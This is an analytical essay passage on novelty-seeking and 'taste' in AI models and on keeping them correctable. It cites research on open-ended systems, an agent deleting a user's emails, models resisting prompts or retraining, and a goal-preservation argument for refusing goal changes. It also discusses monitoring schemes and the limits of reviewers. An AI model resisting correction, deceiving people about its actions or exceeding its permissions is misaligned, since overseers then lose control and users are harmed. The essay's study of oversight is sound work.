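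An agent that avoids deceiving itself may still deceive other people. Musk told Patel that physics is the one thing an AI can't fool, because a badly designed rocket blows up. Patel replied that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had done. He also pointed out that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so seeking the truth in physics doesn't guarantee good values.

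A knowledge-seeking agent also does not distinguish important knowledge from trivial knowledge. Suppose it is 90% sure that a new medicine is safe. Learning the answer would give it 0.47 bits of information on average. Rolling a fair die would give it 2.58 bits, more than five times as much, if it treats the result as an unknown fact about the world. The agent would need some concern for patients to prefer the medical question, and a reason not to test the medicine on people without their consent.

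### Creativity against control

A system can be hard to steer long before it is superintelligent. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses systems that keep producing new things instead of working toward a fixed target. Designers can lose control of such systems because they may reward something other than what they want, and because the resulting agents may pursue something other than what was rewarded.

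Ecoffet and colleagues use evolution as their main example. It selected organisms for survival and reproduction, yet it produced people, who use birth control and devote themselves to art or justice. They think that much of what makes human life worthwhile came from this difference between what evolution selected for and what people pursue. They therefore suggest that designers might sometimes want agents to go beyond the incentives that shaped them. Work on AI safety usually aims for the opposite, which is to keep a system's goals close to the ones its designers intended.

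They don't claim to know how to get the benefits without the risks, and their evidence from nature is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage and did nothing about the problem they were supposed to solve.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose experiments on simple systems to learn how predictable this kind of search is. Researchers could run one search for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies produced similar results, designers could predict such systems with more confidence. Researchers could also test whether a search can find good results in wanted categories without ever producing a strong result in a forbidden one.

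*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-ended system partly by its ability to keep surprising an observer. Whenever the observer stops learning, the system will eventually produce something harder to predict than what came before. Passing a safety test today may therefore be weak evidence that later work will be safe. This seems right, and a fixed story judge fails for much the same reason when training produces stories unlike those the judge learned from.

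They also describe a trade-off among safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. That is too strong as a general rule. In mathematics, a proof checker lets a system try strange ideas quickly and reject the wrong ones, so a better checker can improve safety without slowing the search. The trade-off is more convincing when the quality of checking stays the same.

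The examples from OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents, provide only indirect evidence about a drive toward novelty. In one, an agent started deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. The failure was serious, but the agent wasn't looking for anything new. In another, an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in a registry that had quickly grown to more than 5,400 add-on skills. This shows the danger of adding skills faster than anyone can check them, whether or not the skills are original.

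Supporters of open-ended systems argue that these systems can help with safety by finding weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. Sheth and colleagues accept this but reply that the same exploration can cause failures nobody has tested for. They also suggest that art and games can tolerate more exploration than medicine or robotics. A bad story does little harm because a reader can discard it. But training a model's taste on harmless subjects may still cause harm elsewhere, since training on unpopular tastes has made models give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

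### A firm taste that people can still correct

A model's taste has to withstand some pressure to be useful. If a model praises whichever draft its user prefers, the user learns nothing from its opinion. A scientist who wants help questioning an accepted theory needs a model that can keep disagreeing. But if the model's taste is bad, the same firmness makes that taste harder to correct.

Alexander's most practical argument is that an AI that follows orders is easier to correct. If Musk builds one, he can order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it starts cutting people up. He may be unable to change course if he makes curiosity the AI's basic goal.

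Yudkowsky and Soares explain why an AI might resist changes to its goals. An AI that wants only titanium cubes would judge any proposed new goal by how many cubes it would produce. The AI might correctly predict that a version of itself that sought happiness would be glad it had changed, but it would still refuse because that version would make fewer cubes. A system that wanted only original work might object to becoming a reliable writer of office memos for the same reason. This reasoning applies to systems that plan to protect their goals, and a stable preference for odd stories is not evidence that a model plans this way.

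Others see dangers in too much obedience. Alexander himself worries that giving AIs exactly today's values could permanently prevent moral progress. He eventually wants an AI that can improve on its makers' moral reasoning, but he wants developers to learn how to make AIs follow orders first. Musk doubts that people can control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, so he puts his hope in its values. If he is right about the distant future, those values will need to be stable, but that is a poor reason to give up control of current models, whose developers may still find mistakes in their training.

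Much of the conflict disappears if a model can hold an opinion without insisting on getting its way. A good editor can tell an author that a chapter is dull and still publish it as written. A model could keep its opinion, write what the user asked for, and accept later retraining. Claude Mythos Preview did part of this when it wrote corporate positivity-speak as instructed, though it otherwise tended to avoid that style.

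Resistance to prompts and resistance to retraining can also occur separately, as they did in some of Liu and colleagues' models with reversed political leanings. Those models ignored direct orders, but a writing assistant should be able to keep its opinion and still obey them.

Taste is harder to oversee in an agent that works alone for several days, because it affects what the agent does before anyone can object. People would need to review the agent's choices along the way and be able to stop it at once. They could change its taste more slowly. If every complaint immediately became training data, the model would probably drift toward work that most people find familiar, and a few thousand annoyed users could erase a taste that others valued.

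### Ways to limit the drive

Developers could let the user decide what to make and have the model seek novelty only in how to make it. If asked for a low-cost water filter, the model could try unusual materials, but it couldn't design an art installation instead. Some training methods for mathematics already reward novelty only in correct answers. Users could also turn the tendency down for tasks such as drafting a lease, where few people want originality. The disadvantage is that the model would never pursue a question nobody had asked, which is what Gwern Branwen's proposed daydreaming system is meant to do.

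For systems that choose their own questions, people could decide which results to develop further. Ecoffet and colleagues mention early experiments in which human choices made a search for novelty more efficient, but say researchers still need to test whether such choices make it safer. The amount of reviewing this requires is a problem. If a system produces 100,000 ideas a day and a reviewer can assess 200, even a filter that rejects 99% leaves enough work for five reviewers. The reviewers also can't tell what the filter is missing, because they never see the 99,000 ideas it rejects.

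Sheth and colleagues suggest having automatic monitors that are cheap to run check everything and pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. They also propose limiting how much each new result may differ from the last. Small changes are easier to check, but enough of them can still add up to a dangerous result.

Reviewers should probably have more power to reject ideas for being dangerous than for being dull. Human ratings tend to favour familiar work, so reviewers who could veto anything they found uninteresting might remove some of the strange ideas the system was built to find.

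A third approach is to give models many different tastes. Alexander hopes for a world in which many people each have an AI that follows their orders, instead of one AI with a single goal for everyone. A reader who loves ghost stories would no longer have to settle for the family-dinner story that came second on everyone's list. A mistaken taste would also affect one reader instead of millions.

The gain in variety might be modest, however, because Gu and colleagues' two personal reward models learned much the same preferences. Separate judges built on similar language models might also share many preferences.

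Personal taste can also limit what a reader discovers. A model trained only on the preferences of a twenty-year-old who likes Ovid might supply endless imitations of Ovid and never suggest Horace. The reader might be satisfied and still miss something better. Sheth and colleagues warn that people's preferences may adapt to what machines produce, which would make their approval poor evidence that the system serves them well.

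A writing assistant could combine these approaches fairly easily. When asked for a story, it could look for a form the reader hasn't seen lately, explain the choice if asked, and write something conventional if the reader prefers. An agent that chooses its own research needs closer supervision, because its early choices determine which results people will later have to judge.
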